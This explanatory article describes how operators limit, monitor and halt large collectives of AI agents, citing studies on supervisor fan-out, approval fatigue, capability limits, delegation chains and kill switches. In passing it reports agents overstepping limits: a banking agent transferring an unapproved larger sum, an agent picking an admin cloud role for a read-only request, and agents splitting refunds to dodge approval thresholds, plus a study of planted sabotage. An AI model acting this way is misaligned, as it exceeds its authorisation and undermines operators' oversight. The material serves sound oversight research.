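# How human operators limit, oversee and halt large groups of fast AI agents

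## What is a fast agent collective, and what tools does its operator have?

A fast agent collective is a large group of AI agents that run at the same time, share work or resources, and act faster than the people responsible for them can read. Companies use these groups to write software, look for security flaws, sort email and deal with customers. The operator is the person or team responsible for the agents, with the authority to limit or stop them. An operator can watch one slow agent work but can't watch a thousand, so operators depend on controls they set up beforehand: limits on what agents can access, caps on how much they can do, rules for when an agent must wait for a person, and a way to halt them all.

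### Agents

An agent starts from a language model, which takes in text and produces text. By itself, a model can explain how to refund a customer but cannot move the money. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes two kinds of software that engineers put around the model. The scaffold gives it tools, such as a database or a payment service, and often a memory. The harness runs a loop in which the model plans a next step, the harness turns that output into an action, and the result goes back to the model as new input, until the task is done. Reid and colleagues call a system an agent only if it runs this loop, which excludes a model that answers one question and stops.

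The loop also makes agents hard to vet in advance. Ordinary automation follows steps that a programmer wrote down, which a careful person can read before switching it on. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) distinguishes the two by saying that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". An agent works out its steps while it runs, based on its goal and what it encounters, so those steps don't yet exist when the operator approves the system for use.

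Foster also distinguishes capability from authority. An agent with the right password can delete a database even if its employer hasn't authorised it to do so for the task at hand. Computers have no well-developed way of recording permission that depends on the task. Much of the operator's job is to make agents' capabilities match their authority.

### From one agent to a collective

Agents can start other agents. An agent or program that starts others and assigns their tasks is called an orchestrator. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a commercial example from June 2025, built by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A lead agent analysed the user's question, planned a strategy and launched several sub-agents to search in parallel. These runs used about 15 times as many tokens (the chunks of text in which developers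 measure a model's work) as an ordinary chat. Sub-agents may start agents of their own, and Foster points out that these can keep running after the agent that launched them has stopped.

A collective doesn't need an orchestrator, though. Reid and colleagues treat any channel through which one agent affects another as a link, including messages, structured requests and files that both agents read and write. Two agents that edit the same customer record are linked even if the teams that run them have never spoken. In mid-2026 they consulted a selection of companies and found that, outside coding tools, few had connected their agents on purpose. But agents working for different employees could still affect each other through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

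Agents that share a model and face the same situation tend to act alike, so an operator can't assume that a mistake by one agent will stay with that agent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means of coordinating. They set up background programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. Constant polling might have worked for a single agent, but all of them did it. In one run, they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. In another Anthropic trial, 18 of 30 agents picked the same name for their branch of the code.

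### How large collectives are now

The same Anthropic research includes a collective that worked rather well. The researchers gave 45 agents a machine each, a shared forum and identical instructions to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, built their own tools and specialised in certain kinds of flaw, while a separate arbiter agent decided which findings were new and valid. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities.

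Larger groups followed within months. In September 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents had written in 11 days under one researcher. The proof ran to 13 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step. TechRadar's *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* reports that the human contribution was occasional high-level guidance. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a later run in which 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, were given a list of 60 statements to prove, some definitions and proved results from the earlier work, and a shared database. No researcher steered the run, which took 28.7 hours.

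An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), describes an experiment in which 1,000 AI agents reconstructed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It reports that the lead agent spent its first ten minutes creating five database tables for assigning tasks and sharing notes. Within a day or so, the helpers were also creating subtasks themselves and taking them without waiting for the lead agent. The hardest part of the proof grew into a tree of 2,418 subtasks, up to ten levels deep. The experiment was sealed, and the proof checker Lean could catch any false step, a check that most businesses don't have.

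Outside mathematics, one engineer's request set more than 1,000 sub-agents writing, testing and reviewing code around the clock for eight days to build a prototype operating system, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Routine commercial use can be just as busy. Abnormal AI's *How we average 77,800 agent investigations a day on one shared harness* reports that its email-classifying agents completed an average of 77,800 investigations a day between 29 September and 28 October 2026, or nearly one a second.

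### Where the person stands

Engineers commonly describe a person's place in an automated system as in, on or out of the loop. With a human *in the loop*, the agent proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. The coding agent Claude Code works this way by default, asking before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) acknowledges that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people scrutinize requests less as they pile up. With a human *on the loop*, agents act without waiting while a person watches and can intervene. With the human *out of the loop*, nobody is in a position to intervene, though somebody may read the logs afterwards. One company can use all three arrangements at once for different actions.

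A person in the loop may still have very little influence. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe jobs in which a human approves a decision that the system has effectively already made. They instead distinguish control from oversight. Control acts before or during an action to prevent failure, as when a payment system rejects every refund above a set amount. Oversight either works at the level of policy or reviews what has happened, in order to detect failures, repair them and make future ones less likely. An auditor exercises oversight by sampling last week's refunds and getting the limit lowered.

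In Manheim and Homewood's scheme, an alarm that flags unusual activity is a form of oversight, but it prevents nothing until somebody uses a control in response. The boundary between oversight and control depends on what counts as part of the system. They give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end, which a manager can describe either as one system with a person in the loop or as a machine plus separate oversight. Other writers use the words more loosely. Reid and colleagues, for instance, use "oversight" for everything involved in keeping agents' activity visible enough for people to interpret it and intervene.

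According to Manheim and Homewood, control requires either limits defined in advance or a person's immediate judgement. Fuel injection in a car engine happens too quickly for a person to judge, so engineers set the limits beforehand. Most of what a large collective does is also too quick for a person to judge. But a fuel injector is a simple machine that engineers understand completely. Manheim and Homewood stress that limits become far harder to design when the context changes or the range of possible actions is open, and both conditions apply to agents.

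Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, look at the same arrangements from the user's side and name five roles:

- An operator plans and drives the work, and the agent helps on request.
- A collaborator shares the planning and the tasks with the agent, and can take over its work at any time.
- A consultant gives directions and preferences to an agent that now leads.
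- An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a signature for something consequential.
- An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

Feng and colleagues treat the user's role as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, so a developer can require a very able agent to consult its user at every turn. The user can also be another agent, so in a collective the "approver" of a sub-agent's work may well be an orchestrator. They use "operator" narrowly, for a user who does much of the work by hand. The operator of a collective remains answerable for it in any of the five roles, and with a thousand agents will mostly be an approver or an observer.

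### The operator's five tools

Suppose a retailer runs 1,000 agents that handle refunds and customer records. An orchestrator reads incoming messages and assigns each one to an agent. The agent opens the customer's record, checks the order against the refund policy, pays or declines the refund, and leaves a note that other agents can read. Suppose also that each agent closes a case every ten minutes, and that a third of cases end in a refund, averaging $40. The collective then closes 6,000 cases and pays out $80,000 an hour, with perhaps three people on shift.

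The first control on a refund is the **capability envelope**, the enforced limits on the tools, data, places and amounts an agent can use. The retailer's payment tool sends money only to the card that paid for the order and rejects anything above $500. An agent can open only the record of the customer whose case it is handling. Software outside the model enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the agent following an instruction to keep refunds small. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes a working envelope for the company's coding agent, Codex. A built-in setting lets commands change most files in the project folder and read many files elsewhere on the machine, but blocks network access. OpenAI acknowledges that an agent can still do harm within these limits.

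The envelope allows a $40 refund, and it would allow each of ten thousand such refunds. The operator therefore also needs a **budget**, a cap on what agents may consume or do in a period. The retailer allows $100,000 of refunds an hour across the whole collective. It also caps the number of running agents at 1,000, so that the orchestrator can't respond to a busy morning by starting another 5,000. Foster uses the word a little differently, to mean something the agent itself reasons about, economising as the money runs low. He calls a cutoff imposed on a program from outside a limit. The retailer could tell its agents how much remains, but its cap holds whether or not they economise.

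Some actions within both the envelope and the budget still deserve a person's judgement. **Escalation** means holding an action or problem until a person decides. At the retailer, every refund above $200 and every request to delete a customer's record waits in an escalation inbox, an ordered list that the staff work through. An automated reviewer, a model or program that allows, blocks or escalates each action before it runs, can handle the obvious cases so the staff don't have to. Martin reports a similar check in the Fermat run, where a classifier examined every shell command and file edit before it ran. The three staff can read only so many requests, so a queue budget limits how many the agents may raise in a period and sets what happens to the rest, which might wait until morning or count as refused.

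The person who opens the inbox will find it nearly impossible to answer "Approve a refund of $340?" well without more information. The **evidence bundle** is the material attached to an escalation so that a person can judge it without reading the whole log. For the retailer, it might include the customer's message, the order, earlier refunds to the same card and the policy clause the agent relied on. It should probably also state whether the company could get the money back.

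The last tool is the **kill switch**, any mechanism by which an authorised person or program halts agents and keeps them halted. For example, one agent might mistakenly write in a shared policy file that every complaint earns a full refund. If the other agents start to follow this, refunds triple to 6,000 an hour. Each refund is small and goes to the right card, so the envelope allows it and nothing reaches the inbox. If the hour has just begun, even the budget takes 25 minutes to run out.

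The cost of the mistake then depends on stop latency, the time from the first harmful action to the last. Stop latency is the sum of detection time, decision time and propagation time, which is how long a halt takes to reach every agent. If the staff take six minutes to notice and three to decide, and the halt takes one more to spread, the collective pays about 1,000 refunds in those ten minutes. Roughly 670, worth some $27,000, are wrong. Any sub-agent that the halt misses will keep paying refunds. The note also remains in the file, so the first agent to restart will read it.

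## How many agents can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers studied this question two decades before companies began running hundreds of AI agents. They called the answer fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise at once without performance falling, and found a short formula for it. The formula can give two or two hundred, depending on how long each machine can safely run alone and how much attention it then needs. People in experiments usually manage fewer than it predicts, and software developers who were trying to follow their agents' work in 2026 mostly ran two to four. A person who only approves or refuses what agents propose can in theory cover many more, but most of the 1,053 people Anthropic tested in that role approved a plainly dangerous command.

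### The fan-out formula

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich) describes a simple robot crossing ground scattered with trees and rocks. A person gives it a direction, and it rolls until it has gone far enough or hits something, then stops and waits. Its neglect time is how long it can go without attention before its performance drops below a level the person has chosen as acceptable. Its interaction time is how long the person then needs to work out the problem and get it moving again. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) uses the same idea to study how a person could spend the time left over on other robots.

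Each robot goes through a cycle of neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT), and needs the person only for the second part. One robot therefore takes up a fraction IT / (NT + IT) of the person's time. Dividing one by that fraction gives the number of robots that would keep the person fully occupied:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

The "+ 1" is the robot getting attention now, and NT / IT is how many others the person can deal with before that robot needs help again.

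The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. If an agent can safely run for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, it takes a tenth of a person's time, so one person can supervise ten. If it runs for 20 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, it takes half of the person's time, so one person can supervise two.

Faster agents don't necessarily increase the amount of work one person can supervise. If an operator replaces the ten agents with a model that works ten times as fast but goes wrong just as often per step, each agent can run safely for only 54 seconds instead of nine minutes. An interaction still takes a minute, so fan-out drops from ten to 1.9. Total output stays the same, because two fast agents that spend half their time waiting do about as much work as ten slow ones that rarely wait. Output is limited by how much work an agent can do per minute of the operator's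 attention. Olsen and Goodrich describe the reverse case, in which slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time but doesn't get it to its target any sooner.

The retailer from the previous section has three people for 1,000 agents, or about 333 agents each. If an interaction takes a minute, the formula requires each agent to run for five and a half hours between interactions. At ten minutes a case, that is about 33 cases in a row without help. The three people can look at 180 of the 6,000 cases the agents close each hour, or 3%.

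An operator can try to lengthen neglect time by giving agents better instructions, but writing instructions also takes attention. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that takes its orders in formal logic. It might run unattended for a long time, but writing the orders could take so long that the operator ends up worse off. The same problem can arise with AI agents when a specification takes hours to write.

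### Why people manage fewer than the formula predicts

Interaction time tends to grow with the number of machines, although the formula treats it as fixed. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide it into four parts: checking all the robots to choose which needs help, remembering what that robot was doing, solving its problem, and giving the command. The first two take longer as robots are added. If keeping track of ten agents stretches each interaction from one minute to two, agents that can work alone for nine minutes have a fan-out of 5.5, so ten are too many for one person.

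Neglect time is also hard to measure in advance. Olsen and Wood first estimated it by placing simulated robots at random and timing how long they ran before getting stuck. The estimates were consistently too high because people intervened sooner. Video showed them stepping in when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and setting short goals because they didn't trust it with long ones. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can. In the paper's experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated what people achieved, and the larger the gap between the person's estimate and the robot's ability, the further the result fell below the theoretical limit.

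A person at maximum fan-out is also busy every second. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. By that rule, one person should supervise seven of the nine-minute agents instead of ten.

Cummings and Mitchell's own correction concerns waiting. The original formula is right only if the person turns to each machine the moment it needs help. In practice a machine may wait because the person is busy with another one, or because the person hasn't noticed that it needs anything. They add this waiting time (WT) to the time each interaction takes:

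fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each of the nine-minute agents waits two minutes on average before it gets its minute of attention, fan-out falls from ten to four.

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits by having 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated unmanned aircraft on bombing missions. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. People got different amounts of computer help, from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired automatically unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds.

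Waits averaged 35 seconds when the operator was busy and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed the problem. Waits from unnoticed problems made up 72% of all waiting in the busier session. Including waits lowered predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, with the smallest drop for the most automated system. One group received suggestions for smoothing out busy periods later in the mission, and its members became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. Each group had only three people, so the percentages are rough, and Cummings and Mitchell present even the corrected formula as an upper limit.

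The formula understates how much unnoticed waits matter with AI agents. An agent that stops to ask a question usually does no harm while it waits, but one that has gone wrong without any sign of it keeps working until somebody notices. That delay is the detection part of stop latency.

### Agents that depend on one another, or fail together

These formulas assume that the machines work independently and need help at different times. Driverless taxis can violate both assumptions. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The assistants answer requests from the driving software instead of watching the cars continuously, and the software can reject their advice.

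On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. Some cars sat at dark junctions and added to the congestion, and at about 5.55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service. The cars logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more over the whole period, although some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

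The software handled most junctions. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the requests for help came close together, and fan-out is calculated from averages, which don't account for such clustering. If ten agents stop at once and each needs a minute of one person's attention, the last one waits nine minutes. With 333 agents, the last one waits about five and a half hours.

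Some of the robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the jam could mean freeing particular cars first, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law. An assistant who handles each car separately may not see which one to free. AI agents that edit the same code can conflict in a similar way, and resolving those conflicts takes attention that the formula doesn't count. One developer interviewed for a 2026 study of parallel coding found that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the jobs one after another would have.

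Waymo responded mostly by reducing the number of requests that people have to answer. It can now mark a region as being without power, which gives cars there more context so that they send fewer requests, and it gets an alert when requests about dead traffic signals suddenly rise. A company running software agents could likewise answer a shared question once for all of them, if somebody recognises that they are asking the same thing.

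*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this competition for attention mathematically. Several agents share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Each agent can ask the person or search for the answer itself. An unnecessary question from one agent may delay a question that only the person can answer, so whether an agent should ask depends on what the others need. In this model, giving an agent more work that it can do without the answer can increase the demand on the person, because an agent with other work to do loses little by asking early. Someone relying on the fan-out formula might not expect this result.

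### How many agents developers run

Software developers were among the first to supervise several AI agents at once. They can't do it by reading everything, because even one agent writes faster than a person can read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements that put coding agents' output at 34 to 47 tokens a second, compared with about five for an adult reading.

In June 2026 Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly ran agents in parallel. Most ran two to four at once, most commonly three. The most each had ever run at once was usually between three and eight, though one described sending small, separate jobs to 20 agents in the cloud. The developers tended not to notice when an agent got stuck or asked a question. One said that by the time they got back to the first window, it was hard to remember what they had told that agent to do.

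Long and colleagues then built a tool, ParallelPilot, to help with this. It identifies which tasks depend on each other and proposes an order, logs and summarizes each agent's work, and shows on a dashboard which agents are running, finished or waiting for an answer. In August they tested it on 16 developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each developer had 20 minutes with the tool and 20 minutes without it, on two similar projects of six small jobs each. Four jobs in each project needed coordinating, because two changed the same file and, in another pair, one depended on the other. The researchers varied which project and which condition came first.

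| Average per developer | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Jobs finished, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| "My interventions redirected the agent" (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Feeling of control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

The developers ran about one more agent at once and finished jobs 63% faster. They also reported being much better at noticing when an agent needed them. But the changes in the last two rows were too small to be statistically significant. With only 16 people, the study can't rule out a modest improvement in control, but it shows that control didn't improve nearly as much as awareness did.

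In interviews, some developers said that switching between windows and piecing together what each agent had done was tedious but had kept the work fresh in their minds. When the dashboard did this for them, one described "giving up my internal representation". They knew sooner that an agent had stopped, but not whether its approach was any good. The experiment didn't test whether they could judge this, since nobody had to review the code. Supervising the extra agent may have reduced quality, which Long and colleagues didn't measure.

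The Fermat run used 1,000 agents, far more than three, and the formula explains why. Because a proof checker would catch false steps, the agents could run unattended for the whole job, and no one had to understand what each was doing. In most other work, a person has to judge the result.

### What people catch when they approve actions

Many companies ask the supervisor only to approve or refuse single actions. Each click takes a second or two, so one person seems able to supervise a huge number of agents, but it matters more how many bad actions that person would stop.

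Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment described here. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the coding agent in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command actually ran. The researchers also gave the same commands to Anthropic's automated reviewer.

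The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). The reviewer blocked all but six of the commands that the testers blocked, plus 800 that they had approved. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943 commands, so adding the testers to the automated reviewer would have raised the rate by about half a percentage point.

People also got worse as they went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This is approval fatigue, and the automated reviewer showed no such decline. But fatigue explains less of the result than the drop might suggest. If every tester had stayed as alert as those who met the command early on, they would still have missed about five out of six. (Some of the drop may not be fatigue, either. People who get through 50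 prompts in a session might just be quicker to click.)

Figures from ordinary use fit the same pattern. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though this doesn't prove that they aren't reading them, since most prompts are for harmless commands. Many users have also turned off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

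Other research links this to the prompts themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that the user's review played a part in 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking command to run a setup script also approves whatever the script contains. A person who sees hundreds of such prompts may reasonably conclude that reading them isn't worth the effort. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it can come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

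The 13.6% may not hold outside the test. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if a database was deleted. A developer protecting three years of work might read more closely. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the command was blatant. A subtle one would probably have got past more of them.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison. It sells Claude Code, which includes the automated reviewer, and the figures appeared in the announcement that made the reviewer the default. The 89% covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the reviewer blocks safe ones; a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. I trust the low human figure more than the size of the gap between the human and automated reviewers.

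The low human figure has some independent support. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers working with coding agents, in which 94% failed to detect sabotage the agent had inserted. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code.

### Why attention fails

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) looked at the work left to human operators once machines run an industrial plant. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to a person, who has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

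Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from around 1950 showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. She concluded that people can't monitor for rare faults and that alarms have to do it, which leaves the question of who notices when an alarm breaks. Plant managers sometimes tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down readings, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A person supervising AI agents could similarly click "approve" without noticing what they are approving.

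Supervisors lose vigilance when they have too little to do and develop approval fatigue when they have too much. A permission queue can cause both problems, because the prompts are constant but the dangerous ones are rare. Cutting the prompts to one a week would end the fatigue, but the person answering them might by then have no idea what the agents were doing.

Automation bias adds to the problem. Reid and colleagues describe it as trusting automated outputs too much and no longer maintaining an independent understanding of the task, so the reviewer misses errors. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own, and a permission prompt always presents the agent's decision first. Reviewers also have good reason to approve requests from an agent with a good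 record. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, someone who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time.

Bainbridge also described a problem that better concentration wouldn't solve. A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, then asks a person to check its decisions as it makes them. She called this an impossible task. The person can only judge at a higher level whether the decisions are acceptable, and even that requires knowing what has been going on. Operators in the plants she described came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but someone who opens an escalation from one of 333 agents doesn't get that time.

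Mitchell and colleagues argue that prolonged use of AI weakens the skills that supervisors need. Bainbridge made a similar point about plant operators, whose manual skills declined when they stopped using them. The evidence for AI agents is still limited, and much of it comes from studies of people using chatbots or from developers' own accounts.

### Fewer, larger questions

Claude Code can also present a plan for the user to accept before it starts work. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts.

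Operators should probably ask people fewer, larger questions. Fifty prompts at ten seconds each take a little over eight minutes, which is enough time to read one plan properly. Someone reviewing a plan judges whether the general approach is acceptable, which Bainbridge thought a person could do. They also review it before the work starts, when they still remember what they wanted.

But the 39% doesn't measure how well people catch dangerous plans. Anthropic didn't plant any, and a user may reject a plan simply because it picks the wrong database or does too much. People who see plans may also be the ones who like to review things. Plans generally give the reader more information than approval prompts, too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line, so some of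 the difference between 39% and 3% may come from what people see rather than how often they see it.

The larger risk is that the agent does something other than what the plan describes. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside their permitted workspace but did more than anyone had asked. If the retailer's staff approve a plan to refund customers whose parcels went missing on Tuesday, the payment tool still has to reject refunds to anyone else.

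## How can operators limit what agents are able to do?

Operators limit agents mostly by withholding access to resources such as passwords, tools and network connections, and by building tools that reject anything outside a set range. Together these limits are called the capability envelope. They hold even when the person approving an agent's actions isn't paying attention. But agents can combine permitted actions into a result nobody would have allowed, and some work is too varied for operators to list in advance every action an agent will need. Users also loosen limits that get in their way.

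### Requests and limits

The retailer could tell its agents in their prompt never to refund more than $500. They would usually comply, but the model weighs the prompt alongside the customer's message and everything else it reads. If it requests a $1,200 refund anyway and the payment tool accepts any amount, the customer gets $1,200. A payment tool that rejects refunds above $500 would block that request regardless of what the model had read.

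*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked support agents with a $500 refund limit for an immediate $1,200 refund. The right response was to escalate. A refund went through in 54 of 60 trials when the refund tool had no limit of its own. When the platform enforced the limit, no refund above $500 went through in 60 trials.

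The sixty-out-of-sixty result isn't conclusive, because the experiment records only one attempt to exceed the ceiling, which the platform blocked. Two set-ups that used several agents and enforced no limit also handled the request correctly in 90% and 95% of trials. Agents can therefore behave well without a limit, but the operator has no safeguard when they don't. A limit also doesn't ensure that agents make good choices. In nine of the trials with the ceiling, agents paid out a $500 partial refund that nobody had asked for.

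Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, call this kind of limit tool fencing. An operator can fence a tool by target, so that a search tool reaches only one set of documents, or by value, so that a form-filling tool rejects entries in fields reserved for staff. In both cases the check is part of the tool's own code and runs before the tool can change anything external.

How well a limit works depends partly on where it is checked. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) assume an agent can reach everything on its machine, including any password stored there. By that standard, a limit written in a settings file that the agent can edit is barely more effective than asking the agent to comply.

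### The layers of an envelope

A full envelope for the retailer's case agents might look like this:

| Layer | Limit | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Each agent has its own login | The company's login system |
| Tools | Agents can read orders, pay refunds, write notes and request a deletion, but have no tool that deletes | The agent's software and its login |
| Values | Refunds go only to the card that paid for the order | The payment tool |
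| Data | One customer's record per case | The customer database |
| Network | No connections outside the company | The firewall |
| Amount | At most $500 per refund | The payment tool |
| Duration | Access ends after 30 minutes | The login system |
| Reversibility | Changes to a customer's address stay pending for a day | The customer database |

The other limits depend on each agent having its own identity. If all 1,000 agents log in with the same password, the customer database can't identify which agent sent a request, so it can't restrict that agent to one customer's records. The operator also can't cut off one agent without cutting off all of them.

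A separate identity does little good if it has too much authority. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a cloud role with full administrative control. An automated reviewer caught the mismatch. Ready-made connections to other software also tend to grant too much access. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, gives the example of a mail connection that lets an agent access the whole mailbox when it only has to summarise one thread.

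Safin and Balta argue that a person's approval doesn't make an action reversible. A payment is just as hard to recover after a manager has approved it. Operators sometimes treat approval as a substitute for being able to undo an action. Safin and Balta propose write staging, in which the agent writes a draft and a separate step makes it official, so someone can discard a wrong draft without changing the official record. This is easy where the record system already supports drafts. Elsewhere the operator has to build a holding area, which slows the work down. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, and Tallam would require explicit permission for those.

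### Handing authority from one agent to another

An envelope around one agent is of little use if that agent can start another with wider access. Tallam's rule is that whatever an agent hands on must be a subset of what it holds. At the retailer, the handovers might go as follows:

1. The support manager can refund up to $2,000 and open any customer's record. She authorises the orchestrator to refund up to $500 and to open the records of customers with open cases, until her shift ends.
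2. The orchestrator gives a case agent one customer's record and permission to refund up to $340, the price of the order, for 30 minutes.
3. The case agent starts a sub-agent to summarise the customer's old messages, and gives it read access to those messages for five minutes.

If the sub-agent then tries to pay a refund, the check fails, because a permission counts only if everyone in the chain holds it. In Tallam's notation, K₀ is the set of permissions held by the person at the start, K₁ the set held by whoever she delegates to, and so on. The last agent's effective authority is what all the sets have in common:

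K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

Adding another agent to the chain can shrink K* but can't enlarge it. Delegated permissions expire no later than the permissions they came from. Each delegator cryptographically signs the handover, so the check detects if an agent rewrites its own chain.

The rule also deals with an old security problem called the confused deputy, in which a program with wide authority misuses it on behalf of someone with less. Suppose the message-reading agent asks a payments agent, which can pay any supplier, to send $5,000. When the payments agent acts for the message reader, it has only the permissions that both agents hold, which don't include paying anyone.

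Many existing systems don't work this way. Tallam points out that under OAuth, a common standard for letting a program act on a user's behalf, a program can get broader permissions than an intermediary in the chain had.

Tallam's design has its own gap, because it records only the authority each delegator held at the handover. If the manager loses her refund authority at noon, agents that received theirs at eleven keep it until it expires or someone revokes it, which is a good reason to set short expiry periods. The design is also largely untested. Tallam built the part that makes the decisions, which applied the narrowing rule correctly in every trial within a few millionths of a second, but hasn't evaluated the whole system with live agents.

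Even when operators have correctly limited an agent's authority, that authority can be out of date by the time the agent uses it. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of simulated banking tasks, describes an agent that had a manager's approval to transfer $43,650. The agent found evidence that the right figure was $51,800 and submitted a new request. It read that the request was still pending, then transferred the larger amount 85 seconds later. The manager approved the new figure about three minutes after the transfer. The agent had the right amount but scored zero because nobody had authorised it when the agent acted. A transfer tool that compared the amount with the current approval would have blocked the transfer.

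Under European payment rules, Kodathala and colleagues explain, the code a customer enters to authorise a remote payment must be tied to the amount and the payee, and changing either makes the code invalid. They argue that approval of an agent's action should likewise cover exactly the action that runs. They examined ten software systems for running agents and could measure this property in eight. In four of the eight, something could still change the action after a person had approved it.

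### Approving an effect

The retailer holds every refund above $200 for a person to check. An agent handling a $340 refund could get around this by paying $170 twice, or by refunding $190 and issuing $150 in store credit with a tool the rule doesn't mention. It could do this without trying to deceive anyone, just by looking for another way to finish the job. Claude Code usually does the same when a check blocks an action, and Anthropic presents that as a useful feature.

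Tallam proposes requiring approval for an effect, in this case paying out value. Refunds, credits and free upgrades would all require the same permission, and using that permission would trigger the approval rule whichever tool the agent chose. The same approach works for information. If a rule requires approval only for emails to outsiders, an agent can still disclose a meeting's details by inviting an outsider to it. A rule that requires approval for sending information outside the company covers both emails and invitations.

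Taken literally, though, this would send every refund to the inbox, far more than the retailer's three staff could check. The retailer also needs the payment system to add up everything that agents have paid out on each order, through any tool, and hold any payment that would take the total above $200. The first $170 refund would go through. Another $170 would bring the total to $340, so the system would hold it, whether it was a refund or a store credit.

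Kodathala and colleagues list this kind of splitting as one of twelve ways to attack an approval system. They also acknowledge that approval can't stop effects that the operator's rules already allow. If the rules allow any number of $170 refunds, making requests clearer won't help, because the refunds never go to a reviewer.

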